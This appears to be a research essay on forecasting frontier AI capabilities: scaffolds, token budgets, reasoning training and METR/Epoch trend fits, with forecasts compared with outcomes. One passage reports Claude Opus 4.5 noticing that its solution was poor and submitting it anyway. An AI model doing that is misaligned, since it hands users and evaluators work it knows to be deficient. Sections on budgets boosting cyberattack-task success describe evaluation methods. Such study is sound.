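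The evidence for that conclusion was thin. METR tried a limited set of techniques, had no direct access to the model's weights, and still expected "substantial headroom to remain." OpenAI had also probably done less tuning for dangerous activities, which METR's tasks did not closely resemble. Scaffolds could also lower performance. Two well-known open-source agent programs, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's simplest scaffold with the same model.

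### Predicting a technique's effect from weaker models

A forecaster who knows about a technique can ask how much it will help models that do not exist yet. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, tried to answer this with results from 77 publicly available models. They found that three numbers, each a weighted combination of a model's scores on standard benchmarks, accounted for about 97% of the variation between models. The first is roughly general ability, the second emphasizes reasoning and the third programming. If S₁, S₂ and S₃ are a model's values, its predicted score on a new task is

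1 / (1 + e^(−(a + b₁S₁ + b₂S₂ + b₃S₃))),

where a and the three b's are constants that software fits to the results for that task.

Ruan and colleagues predicted the effect of a prompting technique by fitting this curve twice, once to scores with ordinary prompts and once to scores with the technique. The distance between the two curves is the predicted gain at each level of ability. They tested chain of thought and self-consistency, in which the model reasons through a problem several times and gives its most common answer, on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Curves fitted to the 47 weaker models accurately predicted the scores of the 30 stronger ones. The curves also predicted that chain of thought would help increasingly as models improved, while self-consistency would add much less.

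This is good evidence for the argument from trends, especially because some researchers had said the benefits of chain of thought appear suddenly in large models. Ruan and colleagues also published their fitted curves in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models. The new models followed the curves on several tasks that others had called emergent.

However, the method requires weaker models that already use the technique and show at least a little of its effect. A regulator in 2024 could have used it to predict what chain of thought would do for the next generation of models, but nobody could have used it to predict that chain of thought would be invented.

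### A forecast for January 2026

In February 2025, *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) gave numerical forecasts with dates for scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software repair tasks. These forecasts made a more demanding test possible.

Their forecast used Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. The ratings work like those in chess. Pimpale and colleagues fitted two relationships:

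Elo = a + b × (release date)

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(c + d × Elo)))

The straight line uses only the best models at each date, while the S-shaped curve uses all of them. On past data for 38 models, this method had a typical error of 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for predicting scores directly from release dates. Some of those checks covered only two months, so they gave little evidence about a forecast almost a year ahead.

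Pimpale and colleagues made two versions of the forecast because elicitation mattered so much. Their own simple scaffold gave a model a command line, a Python interpreter and a file editor, and stopped it after 50 messages or 2 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems with this scaffold and 62% with the best public one. The low-elicitation forecast used only results from the simple scaffold, and the high-elicitation forecast added the best public results.

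| | High elicitation | Low elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast for January 2026 | 87% | 54% |
| Score reached | 80.9% | 77.8% |
| Forecast date for 90% | March 2026 | January 2028 |
| Date reached | April 2026 | By September 2026 |

The high-elicitation forecast was fairly accurate. *SWE-bench Verified*, from There's AI For That, lists 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 as the best developer-reported score before the forecast date, 6 points below the prediction. The first score above 90% in these lists is Claude Mythos's 93.9%, from Steel.dev's *SWE-bench Verified*. That model dates from April 2026, a month after the predicted date and within the 95% interval of October 2025 to September 2027.

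The low-elicitation forecast was far too low. A fair comparison needs a similarly plain scaffold, such as mini-SWE-agent, a simple loop with a command line that SWE-bench uses to compare models on equal terms. Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Verified (SWE-Agent Metrics)* gives a February 2026 score of 77.8% for Claude Opus 4.5 in that scaffold, 24 points above the forecast. By 1 September 2026, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* listed Claude Opus 5 at 97% in the same scaffold, 16 months before the forecast date for reaching 90%.

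Some of this miss may come from the test conditions. Mini-SWE-agent can run past 50 messages, and such limits affect scores. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* records that scores rose significantly when Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits in February 2026. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark flawed and has estimated that 5 to 10% of its problems contain errors. A score of 97% may therefore partly reflect models that saw the public solutions in training. But a gap of 24 points is too large for test conditions alone to explain. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that reasoning models might make their forecasts too conservative, because they had fitted the forecasts almost entirely to models that improved through pretraining.

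Together, the two forecasts implied that the best elicitation would add 33 points to a plain scaffold's score in January 2026. It added about 3. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, also saw the advantage of better scaffolds shrink. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best outside scaffolds in late 2024 raised average success on SWE-bench by almost 40% over a minimal scaffold, and even the next generation's strongest models in a minimal scaffold did not match the best existing agents. In later tests, results from the minimal scaffold and the best outside scaffolds converged. AISI could not tell whether scaffolds had become less useful or the benchmark had become too easy to show the difference.

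The forecast of the best available performance was close, but the implied forecast of how much elicitation would add was off by a factor of ten. A regulator who followed the high forecast would have been well prepared, while one who tested models only in a simple scaffold and extrapolated from the results would have underestimated how quickly people with no special skill in building agents would gain access to these capabilities.

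### Small average effects and large individual ones

METR's tests of newer models suggest that the choice of scaffold now makes little difference on average. When METR moved from Vivaria, its own evaluation software, to AISI's Inspect, it ran five models on the TH1 tasks in both.

| Model | Horizon in Vivaria (minutes) | Horizon in Inspect (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 |
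| o3 | 94 | 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 |

The geometric mean of these horizons is about 6% lower in Inspect, but the changes for individual models range from a 35% fall to a 34% rise, and much of that variation is noise. METR compared scores task by task and found a statistically significant difference for two models, GPT-4o and o3, which both did better in Vivaria. It took this as reasonable evidence that these two were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold and its prompts. On the TH1.1 tasks, o3 no longer did better in Vivaria, where its horizon was 116 minutes, compared with 119 in Inspect.

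These differences are small compared with the trend. Even the largest, for GPT-4o, equals about 0.6 doublings, or less than three months of progress at a doubling time of 4.3 months.

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found no clear evidence that these commercial coding tools give models longer time horizons than METR's own scaffolds do. Many programmers had believed that METR was missing a larger effect by not using the tools, because Anthropic and OpenAI had spent much more effort on them. To allow for chance, METR recalculated the horizons many times from random resamples of the results. Claude Opus 4.5 had a longer horizon in Claude Code than in METR's simple ReAct loop in 50.7% of the resamples, about what we would expect if the tool made no difference. GPT-5 had a longer horizon in Codex than in Triframe, METR's more elaborate scaffold, in only 14.5%.

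The commercial tools are designed for use with a person present, but METR's tasks run without one. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering further work to a nonexistent user. Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes followed its plan to the end, noticed that the solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. METR's result therefore covers unattended work, and a skilled programmer working with Claude Code may gain more from the tool.

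Codex can also help greatly on other tasks. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* used another software benchmark to compare Codex with a scaffold that offers only a command line. Codex raised GPT-5's score by 25 percentage points, though METR had found no benefit for that model. This may be partly because Triframe already supplied some of what the bare command line lacked. The gain also varied between related models. GPT-5.4 gained about 4 points, while its smallest version, GPT-5.4 nano, gained almost 15 and overtook the mid-sized GPT-5.4 mini.

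Rankings on SWE-bench Verified also change with the scaffold. With SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 76% and beat MiniMax-M2.1, GLM-4.7, Kimi-K2.5 and Qwen3-Coder-Next, according to Wizwand. With mini-SWE-agent, it scored 68.4%, below all four. The other four models' scores changed by between 0.5 and about 4.5 points.

Such differences mostly cancel out in forecasts of the general level of ability. They matter more when a regulator has to decide whether a specific model can do a specific dangerous task, because a test in a single scaffold could be off by as much as the difference in ability between one generation of models and the next.

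### Larger token budgets

The simplest way to get more from an unchanged model is to let it work longer. Evaluators limit how many tokens an agent may use, partly to save money. For years the limit hardly mattered. In METR's 2024 experiment, agents stopped improving before they reached 500,000 tokens.

That changed with models released from about November 2025. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and the security company Irregular gave agents much larger token budgets on hacking exercises. Recent models made productive use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Older models gained less from the extra tokens. The earlier plateaus alone would have given a forecaster little reason to expect this change.

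Within the range that AISI tested, each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the average success rate. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports a similar pattern, with no plateau, for seven models in simulated attacks on a corporate network and an industrial control system. If this pattern holds for a new model, evaluators could estimate its performance at a large budget from a few runs at smaller budgets. AISI is working on methods for this but still treats it as an open question.

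The pattern does not hold for every kind of work. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested six models on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. They raised the budget from the highest level that evaluators typically use to between 5 million and 30 million tokens:

| Benchmark | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 11.9 |
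| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 0.3 |

For software, the usual budgets were already large, so there was less left to gain. On HealthBench, the models stopped improving within 16,000 tokens. Gains varied widely between models even where the average gain was large. On FrontierMath, McFadyen and colleagues report an average gain of 11.7 points, with a spread of 11 points around it.

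Feedback explains part of the variation. On Humanity's Last Exam, scores rose 15.5 points when the software told models whether each answer was right, and 8.3 points when it did not. Both figures somewhat overstate the gain a real user would get, because a model got credit if any of its answers was correct, while a user would have to know which one to trust. This scoring is more realistic for hacking, since an attacker can usually see whether an attack has worked. *Beyond Success Rate (2026)* found that larger budgets raised scores on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, but did not reliably help on a test of defensive security work.

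A limit on tokens can change the slope of a trend as well as its level. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the tokens an agent needs rise roughly in line with the time a task takes a person, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first and holds back the strongest models most. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, AISI had estimated that the 80% horizon for hacking tasks was doubling every 4.7 months. At 50 million tokens, the longest horizon rose from about 2 hours to about 14. The trend over the past year was also about 60% steeper, which shortens the doubling time by more than a third.

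METR's own trend may be less affected by this problem. When METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code 32 million tokens instead of 8 million, its time horizon barely changed. This result covers only one model and one set of tasks, but it suggests that the large effect in hacking does not extend to all software work.

AISI's two trend lines describe the same models and differ only in how much the evaluators were willing to spend. This weakens the first step in the argument from trends, that measures of AI progress capture gains made after pretraining, because the measures capture only the gains that evaluators looked for. Pimpale and colleagues' forecasts show the same problem. They predicted that by January 2026 good elicitation would add 33 points on SWE-bench Verified but only 11 on Cybench, and they thought the likely reason was that far fewer people had tried to get high scores on Cybench.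 Published results for a dangerous ability may likewise look flat because few people have worked on eliciting it.

A rule that depends on test results would therefore have to specify the scaffold and the budget, or require results at several budgets, as both AISI and McFadyen et al. recommend. Testing at large budgets is expensive for evaluators, who need many tasks and repeated attempts, but an attacker who needs to succeed only once can spend much less. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, an attempt cost about $10 on average and never more than $60.

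## Reasoning models: did a new training method break the trend?

In September 2024, OpenAI added a stage of reinforcement learning that trained a model to reason at length. Unlike scaffolds and token budgets, which change what people get out of a finished model, this changed how the model is made. Defenders of the surprise argument say a trend line cannot predict this kind of change. Skeptics can answer that new methods have driven AI progress all along, and that the line has stayed fairly straight through many of them.

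### How reinforcement learning produces long reasoning

Reasoning training needs problems whose answers a computer can check, such as a mathematics question with a known result or a program that must pass certain tests. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, start from a typical version. The model makes 16 attempts at each problem. In each attempt it writes out its working, up to about 12,000 tokens, and then gives a final answer. A program assigns a reward r to each attempt, for example 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The training software then compares each attempt with the others in its group:

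advantage = (r − the group's mean reward) / (the standard deviation of the group's rewards)

The training method adjusts the model's weights so that attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and the rest less likely. If 4 of the 16 attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If only one succeeds, its advantage is about 3.9, so a rare success has a stronger effect. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. The method therefore works only on problems that the model can already solve some of the time.

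The reward depends on the final answer, so training strengthens any habit that leads to more correct answers, such as checking a step or trying a second approach. The model can learn these habits without being shown how to reason, and they make its written reasoning longer. Khatri and colleagues had to cut off overlong attempts to keep their length from growing out of control during training.

This adds two quantities that developers can scale up. The first is the computation used for the reinforcement learning itself. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one specialized chip) on this stage for its model R1-Zero, which Khatri and colleagues put at 3.75% of the model's pretraining computation. OpenAI used more than ten times as much computation on this stage for o3 as for its predecessor, o1. The second is the computation used for each answer. A model that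 writes 10,000 tokens before answering produces a hundred times as much text as one that writes 100.

Researchers disagree about whether this training teaches a model new ways to reason or makes it use the ones it already has. The answer affects forecasting because, if the model already has the abilities, evaluators could find them before this training by letting the model try each problem many times.

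In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained an open model, Qwen3-14B, on 48,000 mathematics problems and compared its answers to 240 questions before and after training. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. However, 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that had not appeared in 16 attempts by the original. On mathematics tests, the trained model usually solved more problems on the first try but fewer within 1,024 tries. On BoxNet, a reasoning task at which the original rarely succeeded, the share solved within 1,024 tries rose from 34% to 51%. Sampling the original model many times would therefore have revealed much of the gain in mathematics in advance, but missed some of the gain on BoxNet.

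### What o1 and o3 changed

The largest gains came on problems with checkable answers. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest for strong US high school students, and that o1 solved 74%. GPT-4o scored about 5% on the ARC-AGI puzzles. In December 2024, an early version of o3 scored 76% on them, and 88% with about 170 times as much computation.

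The ECI covers more kinds of test. Epoch AI fits one straight line to the record-setting models without reasoning training, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and another to the record-setting reasoning models. The table compares three reasoning models with the non-reasoning line, which is extended about seven weeks past GPT-4.5 for the comparison with o3.

| Model | Release | ECI score | Non-reasoning line on that date | Difference |
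|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 132.6 | 4.0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 134.3 | 8.4 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 136.4 | 10.7 |

At first the break was hard to see. In mid-September 2024, the 90% prediction interval around the non-reasoning line ran from about 127 to 138, and o1-mini and o1-preview both fell inside it. Three months later, o1 was more than 3 points above the top of the interval.

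Even this comparison makes the old trend look more accurate than it was, because Epoch AI fitted the line with models that came out after o1-preview. A line through the five record-setting models from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all released by June 2024, rises by only about 2 points a year and reaches about 130 in December. Going back to 2021 gives a faster rate of 8.3 points a year, which leads from GPT-4 Turbo's score in April 2024 to about 133 by December. Both forecasts are reconstructions, since Epoch AI had not yet built the index. They miss o1's score by roughly 9 to 13 points.

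On the day o1-preview came out, Epoch AI's reasoning line was 4.7 points above the non-reasoning one, or about nine months of progress at the non-reasoning rate. But the models on the two lines differ in other ways too. DeepSeek's models give a cleaner measure of the effect of reasoning training, because the company built its reasoning model, R1, on the same pretrained model as its ordinary chatbot, V3. R1 scored 139.7 and V3 133.1, a difference of 6.6 points. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B from July 2025, one trained for long reasoning and one for direct answers, differed by 5.7 points. A gain of about 6 points equals a year of progress at the non-reasoning rate.

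This gain would hardly have counted under a law based on training computation. If reinforcement learning adds 4% to a model's training computation, as it did for R1-Zero, a model far below a threshold of 10^26 operations stays far below it. Such a threshold also excludes the computation used to produce each answer. The method spread quickly. DeepSeek released R1 for anyone to download in January 2025, four months after the release of o1-preview.

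Another way to isolate the effect of written reasoning is to test models without it. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports results from 43 benchmarks on which models had to answer immediately. GPT-5.5 had a 50% horizon of about three minutes, and the horizon of frontier models has doubled only about once a year since 2019. These tests differ too much from METR's to compare the results directly with METR's figures of many hours. But they suggest that the acceleration depended on models learning to work through problems in writing, since the ability to answer without doing so grew much more slowly.

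### Which part of the change was a surprise?

People who call reasoning models a surprise could mean that nobody foresaw the method, that nobody foresaw when it would arrive, or that nobody foresaw how large its effect would be.

The claim about the method is weak. Researchers knew by 2022 that models do better when they reason step by step, and Cobbe and colleagues had shown in 2021 that a model could improve greatly by producing many solutions and picking the best. In February 2024, seven months before o1-preview, researchers at DeepSeek published the group comparison described above in a paper on mathematical reasoning. Anyone who followed this work could have named reinforcement learning on mathematics as a candidate for the next advance. But there were many other candidates, and most new methods yield little improvement.

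The claim about the date is stronger, because a line through past scores doesn't show when a company will get a new method to work at scale. Even Leicht, who had warned of a new approach shortly before o1-preview came out, gave no date for it.

The record best supports the claim about size, because forecasters misjudged the size of the gains even after they had seen the method work. Pimpale and colleagues published their forecasts five months after o1-preview, and their low-elicitation forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 24 points too low. Others expected too much. ryan_greenblatt had seen fairly compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which could have meant an 8-hour horizon on METR's tasks by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. He concluded that progress had been somewhat faster than the historical rate but without very large jumps, even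 though companies had greatly scaled up reinforcement learning.

So two informed groups misjudged the same new method, one expecting too much from it and the other too little. A regulator who had learned of the method in advance would still have needed to know how much it would add to capabilities.

### One long trend or two shorter ones

The argument for a single trend is that a trend measured over many years already includes the effects of earlier changes in method. Between 2019 and 2024, developers learned to train models to follow instructions, to prompt them to reason, and to connect them to tools. If such methods arrive at a fairly steady rate, a forecaster can extend the trend without knowing what the next method will be.

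METR's longest series is consistent with this view. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) compares two fits, both starting with GPT-2. One uses only the TH1 results, while the other replaces them with TH1.1 results wherever those exist. Both give a doubling time of 196 days, although the points in the second are slightly further from a straight line. Over this period, reasoning training looks like one more contribution to a trend that began five years earlier.

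Growth in the same series sped up greatly after late 2023. The horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 3.6 minutes for the November 2023 version of GPT-4, just under seven doublings in more than four years. It then doubled another six and a half times in only two years. A line fitted to the whole period averages the slow years with the fast ones.

That averaging would have made a forecast much too low. Someone who started from GPT-4's 3.6 minutes and assumed a doubling every seven months would have predicted a horizon of about 39 minutes for November 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes, 21 months earlier than the forecast implied. METR's scale may explain some of this error. Nguyen and Fithian found that longer tasks are hardly any more difficult in the range from 2 to 30 minutes, which models were crossing at the time.

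Growth in the ECI, which does not depend on task length, sped up too. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* examined the 17 record-setting models among 149 released from December 2021 to December 2025. It compared one straight line with two lines that meet at a bend, trying 5,000 dates for the bend. In the best fit, progress rose from 8.3 points a year to 15.5, a factor of 1.85, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 3.1. The bent line also scored better on measures that penalize extra complexity, and did so in 80 to 90% of 2,000 resamplings of the record-setting models, depending on the measure. A similar analysis of METR's data found a 40% acceleration in October 2024.

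But the best-fitting date for the bend was 8 April 2024, five months before o1-preview, and even the late end of its 90% interval, 19 August, was before that release. Taken literally, this means that reasoning models did not start the acceleration, but the early date could also come from the form of the fit. Because the two lines have to meet, the fit cannot show a sudden jump and has to start the steeper line early to reach the higher scores that follow. As a rough check, if we extend the reasoning line in Epoch AI's later data backwards, it crosses the non-reasoning line in February 2024, seven months before any reasoning model existed.

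Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) removed this restriction. It tested eight kinds of curve on four measures: the ECI, METR's horizons, an index of mathematics tests and an index built from WeirdML. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the earlier data, scored its predictions for later models, and repeated this, adding one data point each time. On the first three measures, separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. The line for reasoning models started with a jump and then rose two to three times as fast as the other. Several smoothly accelerating curves did almost as well, so the exact shape remains uncertain.

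The curve that did best could be drawn only in hindsight, because drawing its two lines requires knowing which models count as reasoning models. The result also doesn't show that reinforcement learning alone was responsible. Companies increased both reinforcement learning and the computation used for each answer at about the same time, and Epoch AI did not try to separate the two.

WeirdML showed no acceleration. In that test, models get five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, unlike the conditions in which companies now train them. Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. But the other three measures consist mainly of programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers, and the acceleration may be smaller in other areas.

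A long-run average is good enough for someone who can tolerate an error of almost two years, but most legislatures cannot. They also have to allow for the time it takes to notice that the trend has changed. Kwa and colleagues wrote in March 2025, six months after o1-preview, that the trend "may have accelerated in 2024", but they had data on only a few models. Epoch AI's first test used another nine months of data. In the 15 months after o1-preview, a horizon that doubles every seven months would grow about fourfold, while one that doubles every 3.6 months would grow 18-fold.

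The same delay could happen again. If a new training method added 4.7 points to Epoch AI's forecast for January 2027, as much as in September 2024, the score would be about 175. That is still inside the forecast's interval, so the first model trained with the new method could again look like an ordinary good result.

### Predicting the returns to reinforcement learning

Developers have a better way to forecast these gains than extending benchmark trends. They can measure how a training run is going and predict where it will end. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how reliable such predictions are. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of problems R that a model solves after C units of computation:

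R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the model's score at the start, A is the ceiling it approaches, C_mid is the amount of computation needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the score rises. If B is 1, twice C_mid achieves two-thirds of the possible gain and nine times C_mid achieves 90%, after which more computation adds little.

In the main experiment, Khatri and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. They tested it every 100 training steps on 1,000 problems kept out of the training data. They fitted the curve to the results up to 50,000 GPU-hours, leaving out the first 1,500 hours because early results made the fit unstable. The curve closely predicted the rest of the run, up to 100,000 hours. For a larger model, a curve fitted to 16,000 hours predicted performance up to 45,000. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*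 (2024), a survey, notes that this larger model matched the smaller one with a sixth as much reinforcement learning.

Such forecasts work for a known recipe, meaning a fixed model, set of problems and training procedure. Changing the recipe can change the ceiling. In one test, Khatri and colleagues raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 by computing the model's last layer at higher numerical precision. A forecaster who had fitted the curve to the old version would have concluded that no amount of computation could take the model above 52%, and could not have discovered the mistake from the earlier results.

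Comparing recipes on short runs can also be misleading, because some recipes that looked better at first had lower ceilings. Khatri and colleagues could often detect this by fitting the whole curve, but they first needed some results from each recipe. Their method therefore helps choose among recipes that somebody has already tried.

The forecasts also cover smaller increases in computation than companies make. Khatri and colleagues predicted results at two to three times the computation used for the fit, whereas OpenAI increased this kind of computation more than tenfold between o1 and o3. The curve also predicts success only on more problems of the kind used in training. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, training on mathematics always improved mathematics, but when two models trained on identical problems, often one improved on other tasks while the other got worse. Adding 5,000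 programming problems improved programming but not every other subject. The accuracy of their fitted curves also varied with the training problems and the subject tested.

A developer may know in advance how well its next model will do at mathematics but not whether the same training will make it better at planning a cyberattack, which is the kind of specific danger a regulator might worry about. Only the developer's staff have the early results needed to make the forecast, so outsiders could use this kind of prediction only if companies shared those results during training.

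### The forecast that the speed-up would fade

In early 2026, some people who follow these trends argued that the acceleration was temporary. Companies had started with very little reinforcement learning, so they could increase it tenfold at low cost and get several years' worth of improvement at once. Once reinforcement learning became a large part of the budget, it could grow only as fast as the budget. They expected progress to slow during 2026 and return to a doubling about every seven months by the end of 2026 or in 2027.

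Popst, a commenter on the Alignment Forum, made a similar case about the ECI. He added that its growth sped up at least 18 months before AI coding tools began to help researchers much, so AI assistance probably did not cause the original acceleration. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also thinks some of the speed-up came from reinforcement learning making progress easier, without a matching increase in research effort.

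DeepSeek's figures show why the argument was plausible. If reinforcement learning costs 3.75% as much as pretraining, increasing it tenfold raises the combined cost by about a third. Increasing it tenfold again multiplies the combined cost by about three and a half. The S-shaped curve is a second reason to expect a slowdown, because the gains from a fixed recipe shrink as it nears its ceiling.

So far, the slowdown has not appeared. Faisal reports that METR's November 2026 update gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months, the rate that the early-2026 argument treated as a temporary peak. If the horizon had doubled every 3.6 months through 2024 and 2025 and then every seven months in 2026, the average since the start of 2024 would be about 4.2 months, clearly higher than the reported figure. A trend fitted over several years could still hide a milder slowdown, just as the line from 2019 hid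 the acceleration. One remains possible because METR's January estimate for models released since 2024 was 2.9 months, though on a different set of tasks.

The ECI also shows no slowdown in the first half of 2026. The best score rose about 15 points a year from September 2024 to December 2025, and continued at that rate until Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 in June. No model had beaten that score by 1 September, when the trend line had reached about 165. But the record was still inside the prediction interval, and the wait between o1 and the next record-setting model had been longer.

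The forecast also covered 2027, so it could still prove partly right. But for 2026, simply extending the steeper line predicted progress better than a sensible argument about what had caused the speedup. One reason may be that a new cause of fast progress replaced the old one. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports METR's finding that AI systems doing research work are probably the main reason Anthropic's progress has stayed fast. If so, the one-off explanation could be right about 2024 even though it led to the wrong forecast for 2026.

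## Forecasts read off the curve, and how they turned out

People have used METR's trend to make several forecasts for specific dates, including the prediction that progress would slow in 2026. If the trend makes progress predictable, these forecasts should be accurate enough for lawmakers to plan around. The latest result to compare them with is GPT-6 Astra's, from METR's November 2026 update. The comparisons here treat the working week that Faisal reports as a 50% horizon of 40 hours, although METR changed its tasks after these forecasts were made.

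### A hope that was too high and a correction that was too low

GPT-5 fell well short of the 8-hour horizon that ryan_greenblatt had thought plausible for mid-2025. METR's estimates rose from about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, so they passed 8 hours four to six months later than in that fast scenario.

In a post of 20 August 2025, ryan_greenblatt then lowered his expectations. Growth had sped up in 2025, but he noted that the data also fit a single jump when o3 came out, followed by a return to the older, slower rate. He predicted that agents' task horizon would double about every 170 days for the next two years or so, reaching two weeks, or 80 working hours, around the start of 2028. He also cut his probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15%.

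If the horizon doubled every 170 days from GPT-5's level, it would reach about 15 hours in November 2026 and 40 hours in July 2027. Agents reached 40 hours about eight months earlier than that. He had also calculated that horizons would have to double every 96 days on average for agents to complete month-long tasks 80% of the time by the start of 2028, and he gave this a probability of roughly 25%. The doubling time in METR's November update is 3.6 months, or about 110 days, which is much closer to the 96 days he thought unlikely than to the 170 days he predicted.

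His reading of the 2025 data was reasonable, because a one-off jump and a lasting acceleration look alike for the first several months. But he gave a lot of weight to one release, GPT-5. A reader asked at the time whether OpenAI had designed it to be cheap to run rather than as capable as possible. If so, it would be weak evidence of the pace of progress.

### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

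On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted the longest 50% horizon that any AI model would have on METR-style software tasks at the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. She later explained that she had started from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of about 5 hours. The trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December, and she raised this to 24 because recent growth might be faster.

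A rise from 5 hours to 24 in that time means a doubling about every 5.8 months, and a rise to 40 hours means one about every 4.4 months. Two weeks after she made the forecast, METR released TH1.1, which gave a doubling time of 4.3 months for models since 2023. Her 80th percentile was therefore roughly where progress would end up if it continued at the rate of the previous few years.

She withdrew the forecast on 5 March, after METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. Because the confidence interval was so wide, she didn't take the figure literally and looked at the tasks themselves. METR's set had 19 software engineering tasks that would take a person more than 8 hours. The model had solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably. Elsewhere, agents given very exact specifications had written a web browser and a C compiler, work that would take a person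 weeks or months. She no longer thought it plausible that agents would still fail half the time on 24-hour tasks after ten more months. Her new guess was a horizon of more than 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it.

The 40-hour horizon of November 2026 is at the top of her original range and less than half of her new guess. Assuming the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it passed 24 hours (her first median) around the start of September 2026 and will pass 100 hours (her new guess) around April 2027. Her first median was therefore about four months too late, and her new guess looks about three months too early.

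The two errors have different causes. In January, Cotra assumed too slow a rate of growth. In March, her implied rate was almost exactly right, since 12 hours in early February grows to about 96 hours by the end of December if it doubles every 3.6 months. The error more likely came from the 12-hour starting point. Extrapolating back at that rate from 40 hours in late November gives between 6 and 7 hours for early February, or somewhat more if GPT-6 Astra came out well before METR's update. This is close to Barry's estimate of 7 hours 11 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6 without the public tasks, but the agreement is only suggestive because the new task set could be harder than the old one.

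Forecasts can miss METR's estimate even when the model is already out. After Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, but before METR published its estimate of the model's time horizon, a forecaster asked followers on Twitter to guess it. Their average was 7.9 hours. The forecaster's own first guess, based partly on the model's scores on other benchmarks, was 8.7 hours. Both were well below METR's estimate of 12 hours but comfortably inside its confidence interval, and they may have been closer to the true value.

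### Whether very long tasks are really long

Cotra also had a reason to think horizons might soon grow faster than exponentially. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she argued that longer pieces of human work are easier to split up among people. Several people can't usefully share a one-hour job such as fixing one failing test, because each step depends on what the last one revealed. An eight-hour job, such as writing a simple browser game, is a little easier to divide, although whoever programs the rules keeps needing to know how the graphics work. A month-long project often benefits from a written plan that divides it into pieces, and a project of several person-years almost always goes to a team. It seemed to her that very few tasks are intrinsically a year long, though a mathematician's year of work on a single hard conjecture might be one.

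In its strongest form, the argument implies that agents able to complete 80-hour tasks consistently could make progress on projects of any size. Some agents would manage and divide the work, others would do the pieces, and good records would mean that no single agent had to remember the whole project. Cotra expected this to work surprisingly well for many software projects but not completely, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole could itself be a two-month task.

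Splitting a project helps only if an agent can tell when a piece has gone wrong. Suppose a 160-hour project consists of four 40-hour pieces, and an agent has a 50% chance of completing each. With one attempt per piece, it completes the project 6% of the time. If it can recognize a failure and try each piece up to five times, its chance rises to 88%, provided that the attempts are independent. Attempts are often not independent. GPT-5 failed every time on about a third of METR's tasks near its horizon, and repetition would not have helped with those.

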